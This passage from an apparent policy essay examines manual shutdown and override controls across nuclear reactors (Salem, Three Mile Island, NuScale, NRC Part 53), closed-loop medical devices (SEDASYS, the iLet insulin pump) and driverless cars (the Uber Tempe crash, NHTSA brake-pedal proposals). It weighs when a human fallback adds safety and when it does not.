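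They did so because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water, and their training had taught them not to let it fill completely. They did not realize that this level was a poor guide to how much water was left in the reactor. A light on the control panel also misled them, because it showed only that the relief valve had received the command to close. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half of the core melted.

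In the earlier value formula, cutting back the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island was a wrong activation with enormous harm. The Salem switch could only add protection, whereas the controls at Three Mile Island also let people remove it. The Salem operators needed to know very little, since low water was reason enough to stop the reactor. To know to leave the emergency pumps alone, the crew at Three Mile Island would have had to distrust a gauge and work out where the water was going. The pilots of Lion Air 610 failed at a similar kind of diagnosis.

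Both Salem and Three Mile Island are compatible with a rule under which people can always order a shutdown but cannot easily switch off the cooling that follows it. A regulator who looked at only one of these events might instead want operators to have more power over the reactor overall, in the case of Salem, or less, in the case of Three Mile Island.

### The 1984 rule on failed trips

A failed trip of this kind is called an anticipated transient without scram, meaning that a reactor fails to shut down after a disturbance expected during the plant's lifetime. The NRC was already working on a rule about such failures before Salem. According to its July 1983 memo, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*, the agency had set up a task force a year earlier, and a second group, formed after the Salem failures, helped prepare the proposal.

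The NRC's 1984 rule, section 50.62, requires more equipment rather than training for operators to reach the switch faster. Every pressurized water reactor must have a system that automatically starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine. This system must be different from the trip system all the way from the sensor's output to the device that finally acts.

Neither action inserts the control rods. The extra water carries heat away from the reactor, and stopping the turbine keeps it from drawing off steam that the generators need. Together they limit the rise in pressure and give the operators more time to shut the reactor down another way. The rule still relies on people, but no longer on someone noticing the failure in the first few seconds.

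Some plants also had to add a second automatic scram system. Waterford 3 in Louisiana was one of them, and its *Compliance with 10CFR50.62 Reduction of Risk from Anticipated Transients Without Scram Events* (1988) describes all three additions: the second scram system, the turbine trip and the emergency water supply.

In minutes kept by the NRC, an adviser named W. Kerr questioned how more equipment would address the problems at Salem. He pointed out that the Salem task force had blamed poor maintenance and management, yet its main remedy was a second scram system for reactors made by Westinghouse, which had built Salem's. He also saw no convincing estimate of how reliable existing trip systems were, or of how reliable the NRC wanted them to be.

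Kerr had a point, since a company that neglects one set of breakers may neglect the next. But different equipment is less likely to fail in the same way at the same time, which helps whatever caused the first failure. In the end the rule did not require a second scram system at Westinghouse plants. The NRC had them connect the automatic signal to the second coil in each breaker, which the manual switch already used and which had worked for the Salem operators. This was a sensible repair, and it also left fewer failures in which operators would need the manual switch.

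### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale Power, an American company, has designed a small reactor that should stay safe even if nobody does anything. Each reactor module sits in a pool of water. If the electricity fails, the control rods drop, valves move to their safe positions, and heat passes into the pool without pumps.

The NRC's older staffing rule sets the number of licensed operators for each shift, but it does not cover running twelve reactors from one control room. NuScale first proposed six operators. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company tested this plan on a simulator in August 2016, using three scenarios chosen for their heavy workload and importance to safety. Some involved trouble in several reactors at once. Two crews went through each scenario separately while licensed operators and human-factors engineers watched, and the NRC audited one of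 the two weeks of testing.

Six runs can expose a badly designed control room, but they are too few to measure how often crews make rare mistakes. Crews that failed 39 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all six runs, so even six successes would not rule out a failure rate that high at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This calculation assumes the runs were independent, which probably understates the uncertainty because only two crews took part.

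NuScale later halved the crew. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report, TR-0420-69456, "NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan"* evaluates a minimum crew of three licensed operators with no shift technical advisor. NuScale supported the change with its *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) and asked the NRC to keep the full version confidential. After seeing a simulator demonstration and discussing the plan with both sides, the NRC's advisory committee concluded in 2021 that two senior operators and one other operator could safely run up to twelve modules. The NRC accepted the plan.

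The NRC created the advisor position after the Three Mile Island accident so that each shift would have someone with engineering training to help the crew recognize and diagnose trouble. According to an NRC staff paper, NuScale cited better control-room displays, better-qualified senior operators and less reliance on operator actions as grounds for dropping the position.

The last of these matters most. If the reactors stay safe without help, a slow or overloaded crew mainly threatens electricity production. The simulator trials still matter because a confused crew can also do harm by acting. For a newer NuScale design, the US460, the NRC reviewed the process for designing the control room before the design was complete and left later checks to confirm the result. That seems defensible only because the reactor relies mostly on physics to stay safe.

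### What Part 53 requires

NuScale had to argue for an exception to a rule written for older plants. The NRC has since turned the idea behind that exception into a general rule, Part 53, which developers of new reactors can choose instead of the older licensing rules. The NRC published the final rule on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, according to its *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal* (2026).

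Under Part 53, a plant needs individually licensed operators unless it qualifies as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) sets five conditions for this, in section 53.800:

1. The plant meets the NRC's safety criteria, including its limits on radiation doses, without relying on anyone to act in an accident.
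2. A systematic risk assessment shows that the plant can also handle the other events it analyses without human action.
3. No function that the plant needs for safety depends on a person.
4. Plausible human mistakes cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures do not plausibly require someone to operate them by hand.
5. The plant has adequate layers of backup protection without any important human action.

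The condition on human mistakes would exclude a plant in which operators could repeat what happened at Three Mile Island. It is much harder to meet than a promise that the plant can run unattended, because the designer has to consider people who do the wrong thing as well as those who do nothing. Another part of the rule addresses the misleading light and requires displays at every plant to show directly whether important relief and safety valves are open or closed.

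The NRC changed the condition on backup protection after its 2024 proposal. The earlier wording seemed to require every layer to work without people, which a commenter called excessive. In its replies, the NRC (2026) agreed that operators could contribute to a layer as long as the plant did not need them to. It refused a request to name digital software as a way to make safety features immune to human error, because it wanted something more robust, such as an inherent property of the design. Automation can still help a plant qualify, but a control program alone does not meet the condition.

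A commenter also suggested that 72 hours without human action should be enough, but the NRC rejected any fixed period. The plant has to reach a defined end state without human action, however long that takes, so a design that only postpones the need for an operator does not qualify.

A plant that meets all five conditions can use "generally licensed" operators. The company trains and tests them under an NRC-approved programme and sends the agency their names once a year. They do not apply to the NRC individually or take the medical examinations that other reactor operators need. The NRC estimated that this would save a facility about two million dollars.

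These operators must still be able to stop the reactor. The 2024 proposal required an immediate shutdown capability only at self-reliant plants, even though those plants need it least. A commenter noted that individually licensed operators might work off site and that the proposal did not ensure they could order a shutdown from there. The NRC agreed, and the final section 53.730(b)(8) requires both kinds of plant to give licensed operators "the capability of immediately initiating a reactor shutdown from their location". That location does not have to be a control room or even be on site.

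### A button that the safety analysis ignores

Part 53 therefore requires a shutdown button at plants already shown not to need one. US reactors have long had similar protection. The NRC's *Issue 90* describes "anticipatory" trips, automatic signals that shut a reactor down at the very start of a disturbance. Safety analyses do not rely on these trips, but the trips let the plant avoid a rougher shutdown later.

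The main reason to keep an uncredited button is that the analysis may be wrong. It covers only the events that somebody thought of, and its estimates of equipment failure may be too low. Part 53 defines defence in depth as an arrangement in which "no single layer of defense, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". People may also want to stop a reactor for reasons that its sensors do not detect, such as an intruder or a report of damage. The rule also lets a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if public safety requires immediate action and an operator approves, which suggests that the NRC does not believe designers have foreseen everything.

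A needless shutdown also usually does little harm. The owner loses some electricity sales, and the equipment goes through a disturbance its designers planned for. The button can therefore be worth keeping even if operators rarely need it.

An advantage of giving the button no credit is that the designer has to make the reactor safe without relying on the operator. If the operator is slow, the plant loses an extra layer of protection, but its safety case still holds. In the 737 MAX, by contrast, Boeing's assumption that pilots would react quickly helped to justify weaker protection.

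The first argument against requiring a manual shutdown button is that a trained person must watch the reactor all year, which costs much more than the switch. One commenter argued that simulator training was too great a burden for operators who have no safety function. The NRC kept the requirement, although it also said that these operators have "minimal safety impact". Those two positions are hard to reconcile if the operators train only to press a button. They make more sense if the operators also maintain the plant and judge unfamiliar emergencies, as Part 53 expects, but then the cost is for the whole job, and the button does little to justify it.

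The manual button may also fail when the automatic shutdown does. The shutdown requirement in section 53.730(b)(8) does not itself require the manual route to be separate from the automatic one. If both send their signals through the same computer, a fault there could disable both, and a routine test on a healthy plant would not reveal the weakness. An operator in another town also needs a communications link, which can fail or be attacked. A better test, suggested by what happened at Salem, would be to disable the automatic route on purpose and see whether the manual one still shuts the reactor down.

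Mistaken shutdowns may also become more harmful. In May 2026 the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for very small reactors, with a presidential deadline of 23 November for the final version. In *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), the NRC expects some of them to serve remote communities and military bases where the grid is unreliable or absent. Shutting down the only source of heat and power in an Arctic town in January could endanger people, even if the reactor is safe. That is a reason to provide backup power and to guard against accidental use of the shutdown button. Asking the operator to confirm the shutdown would delay it by a few seconds, which should be acceptable for a reactor that can stay safe without operator action.

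## Closed-loop medical devices and manual fallback

A stop control is not enough on an insulin pump, because the patient still needs the right doses after the pump stops. Operators can usually shut down a reactor without hurting anyone, but a person with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, and cannot safely go without it for long. Without enough insulin, blood sugar rises and acids called ketones can build up to a life-threatening level within hours, a condition called diabetic ketoacidosis. An overdose can lower blood sugar enough to cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness.

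A closed-loop insulin system sets insulin doses automatically. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. An algorithm compares the reading with a target and sets a dose, which a pump delivers through a thin tube that ends under the skin. The system is called closed-loop because later readings reflect the effect of that dose, and the algorithm uses them to adjust the next one.

People who dose by hand do the same job with arithmetic. Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate and lowers blood sugar by 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Someone about to eat 60 grams, with a reading of 240 and a target of 120, needs six units for the meal and three as a correction. If insulin from an earlier dose is still working, they subtract that amount. The two ratios differ between people and change over time, such as when a child grows. Users of many automated pumps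 still have to count carbohydrates and sometimes add corrections.

### What the FDA recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates closed-loop devices, including insulin pumps and some ventilators and anesthesia machines. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) contains recommendations for manufacturers. These are not binding, even where the document says "should", and a company can take another approach if it satisfies the underlying law.

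Many of the FDA's recommendations concern fallback modes. If a sensor comes loose, for example, a drug pump might alert the user and continue at a preset rate. The FDA recommends that the device explain why it changed mode, how much drug it has given, how the patient's vital signs have changed and how to fix the problem. The fallback mode should not get in the way of a user who needs to take over, and its designers should consider how long that user will take to react. When automatic dosing resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Otherwise the algorithm might not account for a recent injection and give too much.

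A believable but wrong sensor reading may not trigger the fallback mode, so the device could keep acting on it, much as MCAS on the 737 MAX acted on readings from a faulty sensor. The FDA therefore also suggests fixed limits on the dose, how fast it can change and the total over time.

Alarms have a similar weakness, because a closed-loop device can hide the problem it is correcting. For example, a device might keep increasing the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure while a patient slowly bleeds. The pressure would look steady, the monitor's alarm would stay silent, and staff could miss that the dose had doubled. The FDA recommends that devices show current and past doses, and warn the user when they have delivered their maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

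The FDA asks manufacturers to plan for automation bias, skill decay, complacency, and loss of situational awareness. Complacency means checking a device less often because it seems accurate. Loss of situational awareness means knowing less about the patient or the device because the device makes and carries out the decisions. A nurse who checks the screen regularly can still lose awareness if it shows only that all is well.

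The FDA suggests training sessions in which people experience automation failures, failed alarms and their own complacency. This seems more promising than a warning in a manual, because a warning did not protect the students in Skitka's experiment.

When a device's instructions rely on the user to recognize a dangerous condition and intervene, the FDA recommends that manufacturers provide test results showing that this reliance is adequate. An equivalent recommendation in aviation would have changed the 737 MAX assessment. The FDA warns that simulations may miss some errors, so manufacturers may have to test during real treatment. It also suggests that devices log every clinician intervention and every switch to a fallback mode, which would make rescues harder to overlook than the one on Lion Air 043.

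The FDA also recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop medical controllers, or an equivalent method. The 2020 edition, as the FDA cites it, has clauses on hazards, fallback modes, alarms, usability, data logging, instructions for use, and disturbances, such as a second drug that changes how the patient responds to the first. A manufacturer that claims to meet the standard has to address these subjects in its design and documents. The standard mainly covers how to develop a device, so meeting it does not by itself show that a tired parent can take over from a pump at night.

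### SEDASYS and the anesthesia professional on site

SEDASYS was a machine that gave propofol, a sedative, to healthy adults having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and its label limits its use to clinicians trained in general anesthesia. Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed the machine so that doctors and nurses without that training could use it.

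According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), a clinician chose the dose rate and the machine monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. The machine prompted the patient with a sound or vibration to squeeze a handset, and used the responses to limit increases in the dose. If blood oxygen fell to 92 percent, the machine paused the drug and later resumed at a lower rate. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell further, the machine stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. The machine left the clinician to respond to low blood pressure, because the drug might not be the cause.

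SEDASYS thus automated the stop control. But stopping propofol does not open a blocked airway. The remaining human task was to take over by lifting the patient's chin or pushing air into the lungs with a mask, which required practice.

An outside panel recommended approval in 2009, but the FDA at first rejected SEDASYS, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported. In the main trial, colonoscopy patients on SEDASYS had less oxygen loss than patients on the usual sedatives, but they more often became sedated more deeply than intended. The FDA approved it in May 2013 on two main conditions. An anesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available, though not necessarily in the room. The team member giving the sedation also needed training in propofol's effects and in managing a patient's airway, and the label said this person should have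 no part in the procedure.

The FDA also decided in advance what evidence could justify removing the first condition. One study would follow 866 patients to check whether trained users responded to every alarm. A single confirmed failure to respond could keep the condition in place. A second study would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anesthesia professional had to rescue a patient whose breathing the team could not manage. Two rescues, or one caused by poor training, would fail the test.

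This test is demanding. If one patient in 1,000 needed a rescue, a study of 7,430 would see about seven on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be only about 0.5 percent. A pass would therefore be strong evidence that the true rate was lower. But a machine that needed a rescue once in 5,000 patients, five times better than the threshold, would still fail about 44 percent of the time, even if training was never to blame. A manufacturer could therefore run a large study on a good device and still fail, though such a strict test may be justified before removing a protection against death.

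Users in the alarm study would have recent training and would know that researchers were recording their responses, so they would probably pay more attention than they would after two uneventful years. Repeating the study later would test for complacency, which an early study can easily miss.

The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew SEDASYS in March 2016, apparently with the restriction still in place. Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reports that only a handful of facilities had adopted it and that the company said it wanted to invest in faster-growing products. The company was also cutting about 3,000 jobs in its device business. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* reports that anesthesiologists strongly opposed the system, arguing that automated sedation could endanger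 patients.

Doctors also had reasons to dislike the machine itself. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, point out that it could lower the dose automatically but not raise it, that its dosing schedule was too slow for busy clinics, and that it was not approved for deep sedation. The machine had also been under a Class 1 recall, the FDA's most serious kind, since May 2015, according to *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in a database run by the investigative journalism group ICIJ.

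The staffing condition probably hurt sales too. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put the cost of sedation at about $2,000 per procedure with an anesthesia professional and $150 to $200 with the machine. If a clinic paid that difference for every patient, and one in 1,000 needed a rescue, each rescue would cost about $1.8 million. That could still be worthwhile if most rescues prevented a death. Having one professional cover several rooms would cost less per patient, but a clinic with one room would lose most of the saving from using the machine. So SEDASYS does not show that automated sedation was unsafe, or that it was safe enough without an expert nearby.

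### An insulin pump without manual doses

The iLet bionic pancreas, an insulin pump made by Beta Bionics, gives its users far less control than most pumps do. They enter their body weight to set it up. At meals they choose breakfast, lunch or dinner and say whether they are eating their usual amount of carbohydrate, more than usual or less than usual. They can also move the glucose target slightly up or down. They cannot change a dose or order a correction through the pump.

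*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022, *New England Journal of Medicine*) reports the main test of the iLet. The trial randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79, at 16 US centres, to 13 weeks with the iLet or with their usual insulin treatment. Everyone had a continuous glucose sensor. About 30 percent of the usual-care group already used partly automated pumps, so the comparison treatment was reasonably strong.

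| Result over 13 weeks | iLet (219 people) | Usual care (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months | Fell from 7.9% to 7.3% | Stayed at 7.7% |
| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 65% | 54% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dL | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Severe low-sugar episodes | 10, in 10 people | 3, in 2 people |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | None | None |

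After adjusting for baseline differences, Russell and colleagues found that iLet users spent 2.6 more hours a day in the target glucose range, with no significant difference in time spent at very low glucose. This is good evidence that many people can control their blood sugar well without counting carbohydrates or correcting doses by hand.

The evidence on severe lows, which require another person's help, is much weaker. There were 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care. The difference was not statistically significant, but 13 episodes are too few to rule out a serious increase. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 9 times the usual-care rate. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a 2025 meta-analysis, put the odds of a severe low at 2.2 times those under usual care (interval 0.83 to 5.94).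 Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis appears to count some participants in the same trial more than once.

The trial also recorded 214 episodes of high blood sugar with the iLet and two with usual care. Nearly all of the iLet episodes came from failures of the infusion set, the tube and its tip under the skin. Comparing the two counts is misleading because the protocol required reports of these failures only from the iLet group, and Russell and colleagues found less prolonged high blood sugar in that group overall. The iLet count still shows how often users had to deal with a failure that the algorithm could not fix.

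In a follow-up study, 90 people from the usual-care group switched to the iLet for 13 weeks. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a collection of conference abstracts, reports that their average blood sugar improved. One adult had two severe lows under usual care and two more with the iLet. A child developed ketoacidosis after an infusion set failed.

None of these results isolates the effect of removing manual corrections. The trial compared two whole treatments, so the iLet might have done even better with a correction button, or worse if people had used the button too often. Impatient users can give a second correction before the first has finished working, which would be a wrong activation. A trial of the same pump with and without the button would measure the effect of removing it.

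Some signs suggest that a few users need more control. Nineteen of the 219 people stopped using the iLet before the trial ended, though not necessarily for this reason. Doctors prescribed two children separate long-acting insulin because their blood sugar stayed high even when the pump delivered the most its algorithm allowed. A frustrated user could also get extra insulin by announcing a meal they don't plan to eat. This would be a poor substitute for a correction button, since the algorithm would treat the false meal as a real one.

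### What the user does when the pump fails

Removing manual corrections from the iLet did not remove the need for an emergency fallback. Different failures require different things from the user.

| Failure | What the iLet does | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose readings stop | Continues at a background rate it has already worked out, and still gives meal doses | Measure blood sugar with a meter and enter the results, so that the pump can correct |
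| Infusion set fails | Keeps pumping, but the insulin may not reach the body | Check for ketones, replace the set and inject insulin if necessary |
| Pump stops completely | Delivers nothing | Return to injections until a replacement arrives |

When glucose readings stop, the fallback mode handles most of the problem, and the user needs only a glucose meter. An infusion-set failure is more dangerous, and a manual correction button would not help, because the extra insulin would go through the same blocked or loose tube. Like the operators at Salem, the user needs a second route, in this case a syringe or an insulin pen.

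The case for removing routine adjustments does not extend to the emergency fallback. People make corrections often enough for a 13-week trial to show whether they can do without them. Complete pump failures and ketoacidosis are much rarer, so the same trial provides little evidence about whether someone could safely live without an insulin pen, a glucose meter and the knowledge to use them. Removing those would require evidence that the pump almost never fails, or that help would always arrive in time.

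### Dosing by hand after years of automation

Someone who has used an iLet for five years may not have calculated a dose in that time. They may have forgotten how, and even if they remember, their old ratios may be wrong. A child who started at seven probably needs much more insulin at twelve.

The iLet trial cannot show how serious this problem is, because thirteen weeks is too short and every participant had already used insulin for at least a year, so they had some experience to fall back on. Future users might start on an automated pump soon after diagnosis and never learn to dose by hand. Bainbridge had the same worry about the next generation of plant operators.

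Research on skill decay in other tasks gives some reason for concern. Insulin users keep some related skills because they still see their glucose readings, announce meals and change infusion sets. But they stop practising calculating insulin doses, a skill that resembles the unaided navigation that the airline pilots in Casner's study struggled with.

Two trials of fully automated insulin delivery in type 2 diabetes offer only limited evidence about manual fallback. In *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy*, a 2021 trial in dialysis patients, one of 26 people had severe hypoglycemia during the period assigned to automated delivery, after the system had been off for at least 24 hours. This illustrates the risk of time without automation, but one case cannot show that the person had lost any skill. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery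 in adults with type 2 diabetes*, a 2023 trial, 26 people using the automated system had six device faults, none of which led to harm. Most people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, so they usually have more time to deal with a failure than people with type 1.

A direct study would ask people who had used automated pumps for one, three or five years to dose by hand for a few days under supervision. Researchers could compare them with people who still dosed by hand. The study should include pump users who had never learned manual dosing, since they are likely to have the most trouble.

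The pump itself could help with outdated ratios. After the 13-week iLet trial, users returned to their usual treatment for two to four days and were randomly assigned either to follow dosing guidance from the iLet or to go back to their old doses, according to *The Insulin Only Bionic Pancreas Pivotal Trial* from Lurie Children's. Guidance based on recent insulin use seems likely to be safer than doses remembered from years ago, particularly for a growing child. But it has to be available outside the pump, because a broken pump may not be able to display it.

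In an emergency, manual control also doesn't have to be as good as the pump's, because the user only needs to avoid dangerous highs and lows for a day or two. A short written plan with current doses, a spare pen and a phone number for the clinic might be enough for most people. Once a year, clinics could ask the user to work out a dose from the plan and show how they would inject it.

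## Cars without steering wheels or brake pedals

A person whose insulin pump fails usually has hours to switch to injections, but someone who has to take over from an automated car may have only a few seconds. Developers of these cars nevertheless began by relying on a human backup.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Uber's safety driver sat behind a working steering wheel and brake pedal. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the ADS made a mistake.

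According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at about 44 miles an hour. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

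The automated driving system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such cases, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The car travelled about 65 feet during that second. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver took hold of the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg and braked just afterwards.

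Uber's safety driver had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that she had spent about a third of it looking away from the road. The brake pedal worked, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber depended on someone noticing a rare failure at the end of a long, dull watch. That is unreliable even without a phone, because people become less attentive the longer they monitor something, an effect called vigilance decrement.

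The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about complacency. The company had cut its crews from two people per car to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the recordings from its in-car cameras. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, relying instead on a human operator whose attention could lapse. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

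Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Because a person was behind the wheel, the courts had someone to hold responsible, even though the driver's presence had not protected Herzberg.

### How long a takeover takes

Most laboratory studies of takeovers give the driver a clear warning, which the Tempe driver got too late to use. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 drivers in a motorway simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so in non-emergency conditions. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. At the speed of the Uber car, a vehicle would travel about 300 and 400 feet in those times.

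Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer when they held a phone or another device. The practice effect suggests that many experiments overestimate how quickly a human backup would respond, because a driver on an ordinary road may not have taken over for months.

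In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back the wheel. Manual controls can therefore work well for a planned handover, such as leaving a motorway, but be nearly useless in a sudden failure. Waymo and other robotaxi companies responded by designing cars that never require a passenger to drive. This removes the problem of the inattentive driver, but it leaves a wheel and pedals that nobody in the car is meant to use.

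### US rules written for a driver

US car makers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and investigates cars that appear to break them. Many of the standards assume a human driver. The brake standard provides that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR*, 2026).

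In May 2019 NHTSA consulted the public on how to test cars without steering wheels or brake pedals. The existing brake test required a driver to press the pedal, so a car without one could not pass, even if its brakes were excellent. NHTSA addressed crash protection first, in a final rule of March 2022 that adapted 13 standards to cars without a driver. The US Department of Transportation said occupants must get the same protection as in other cars.

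The 2022 rule also defined "manually operated driving controls," and the later proposals depend on that definition. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) explains that these are controls with which an occupant can continuously steer the car or change its speed. They count if an occupant could use them, even if no one does, so a robotaxi with an unused steering wheel must still meet every rule written for a human driver.

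The March 2026 proposal would remove the requirement for a gear display in cars without manual controls. The display exists to stop drivers from choosing the wrong gear, so it has no purpose once software changes gear. Removing the brake pedal is harder to justify because a pedal can also help when the automated driving system (ADS) makes a mistake, which can still happen without a human driver.

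By early December 2026, only the crash-protection rule was final.

| Subject | Change for cars without manual controls | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Crash protection | Adapts 13 standards | Final, March 2022 |
| Gear display | Drops the requirement | Proposed, March 2026 |
| Windshield defrosting and wiping | Makes exceptions | Proposed, March 2026 |
| Tire information placard | Allows more flexibility | Proposed, April 2026 |
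| Brakes | Drops the pedal and the hand or foot control for the parking brake | Proposed, June 2026 |
| Lighting | Allows cyan lamps that show when the ADS is driving, and automatic turn signals | Proposed, October 2026 |
| Driving ability of the ADS | Would create a driving test | Still in development |

*NHTSA proposes cyan lights for robotaxis, following Mercedes/China* (Dow, 2026) reported the lighting proposal. On 3 December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 quoted NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that final rules would come soon (*美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确*, 2026).

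### The June 2026 brake proposal

NHTSA's brake proposal, published on 26 June 2026, would remove the pedal requirement only for cars with no manual controls. Two law firms summarize the differences, Sidley in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* and Crowell in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

| Requirement | Car with manual controls | Car without them |
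|---|---|---|
| What applies the main brakes | A foot pedal | An on-board system |
| What applies the parking brake | A hand or foot control | An on-board system |
| Where the measured stopping distance begins | When force reaches the pedal | When the electronic brake command goes out |
| Who must be able to see the brake warning light | The driver | People in every seat |
| Maximum stopping distance | Existing limits | The same limits |

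The on-board requirement rules out a car that can brake only on a signal from outside, so the car can still stop itself if the phone network fails. NHTSA would also let manufacturers use new kinds of parking brake in all cars, as long as a mechanical device holds the car for five minutes on a 20 percent slope without electrical power.

Keeping the stopping distances preserves less protection than it may seem to, because both measurements begin after someone or something has decided to brake. This is a fair way to test the hardware, since the existing test also leaves out a human driver's reaction time. But a human driver has passed a driving test, and the federal standards contain no equivalent for an ADS. Uber's car in Tempe could have met the stopping-distance limit comfortably, because its fault was in deciding when to brake. Sidley quotes NHTSA acknowledging that the proposal does not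 cover whether the brakes act "appropriately given a specific driving scenario."

NHTSA plans to deal with that separately. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rulemaking in which NHTSA would first ask the public how to assess an ADS, aiming eventually to develop objective and repeatable tests. IT之家 reports that NHTSA and an industry body are developing a driving test that uses movable dummy cars and pedestrians to recreate traffic, and that several companies have taken part in trials at a mock intersection. Until the test is ready, NHTSA relies on its power to investigate defects and order recalls, which usually means acting after something has gone wrong.

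The main dispute about the proposal is over this order of events. In *NHTSA FMVSS 135 TTD Comments* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, writing for a federation of transport unions, wants NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and set enforceable standards for automated cars first. In NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, Morrison says the agency is removing pointless barriers while strengthening the requirements that matter.

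The unions are right that a performance standard should come first, but a brake pedal is a poor substitute for one, because it will rarely prevent a crash if nobody is sitting in front of it and watching the road. The pedal requirement is also useful for oversight. A company that wants to leave the pedal out has to ask NHTSA for an exemption, which lets the agency examine the design and attach conditions. NHTSA expects individual exemptions to become unnecessary once the new rules are complete. On the day it issued the brake proposal, it also withdrew a planned voluntary programme that would have required participants to report on their operations. The main effect of dropping the pedal requirement would therefore be that the regulator sees less beforehand. NHTSA could avoid this by requiring the same safety information from every maker of a car without controls.

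### Giving the passenger a way to stop

NHTSA also argues that a brake pedal could be dangerous in a driverless car. A passenger might press it by accident or out of boredom, and the car would brake hard in traffic even though the ADS had detected no hazard. In the value formula, these are wrong activations. They could easily outnumber the useful ones, since most passengers will be looking at their phones when a real failure occurs.

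The agency nevertheless expects passengers to have some way of telling the car to stop. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, the method would probably vary by manufacturer. But the proposal does not require one, and NHTSA wrote that it was "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should give the order or how the ADS should respond. The proposal would require a brake warning light that every passenger can see, so a passenger could learn that the brakes were failing without having a guaranteed way to respond.

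In 2020 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published *Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption*, which recommends an emergency stop, an emergency call, or both. According to WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles*, the stop function brings the car to a controlled halt, after which the company can restart it. The call function connects the passenger to staff, who can then have the car pull over or take another route.

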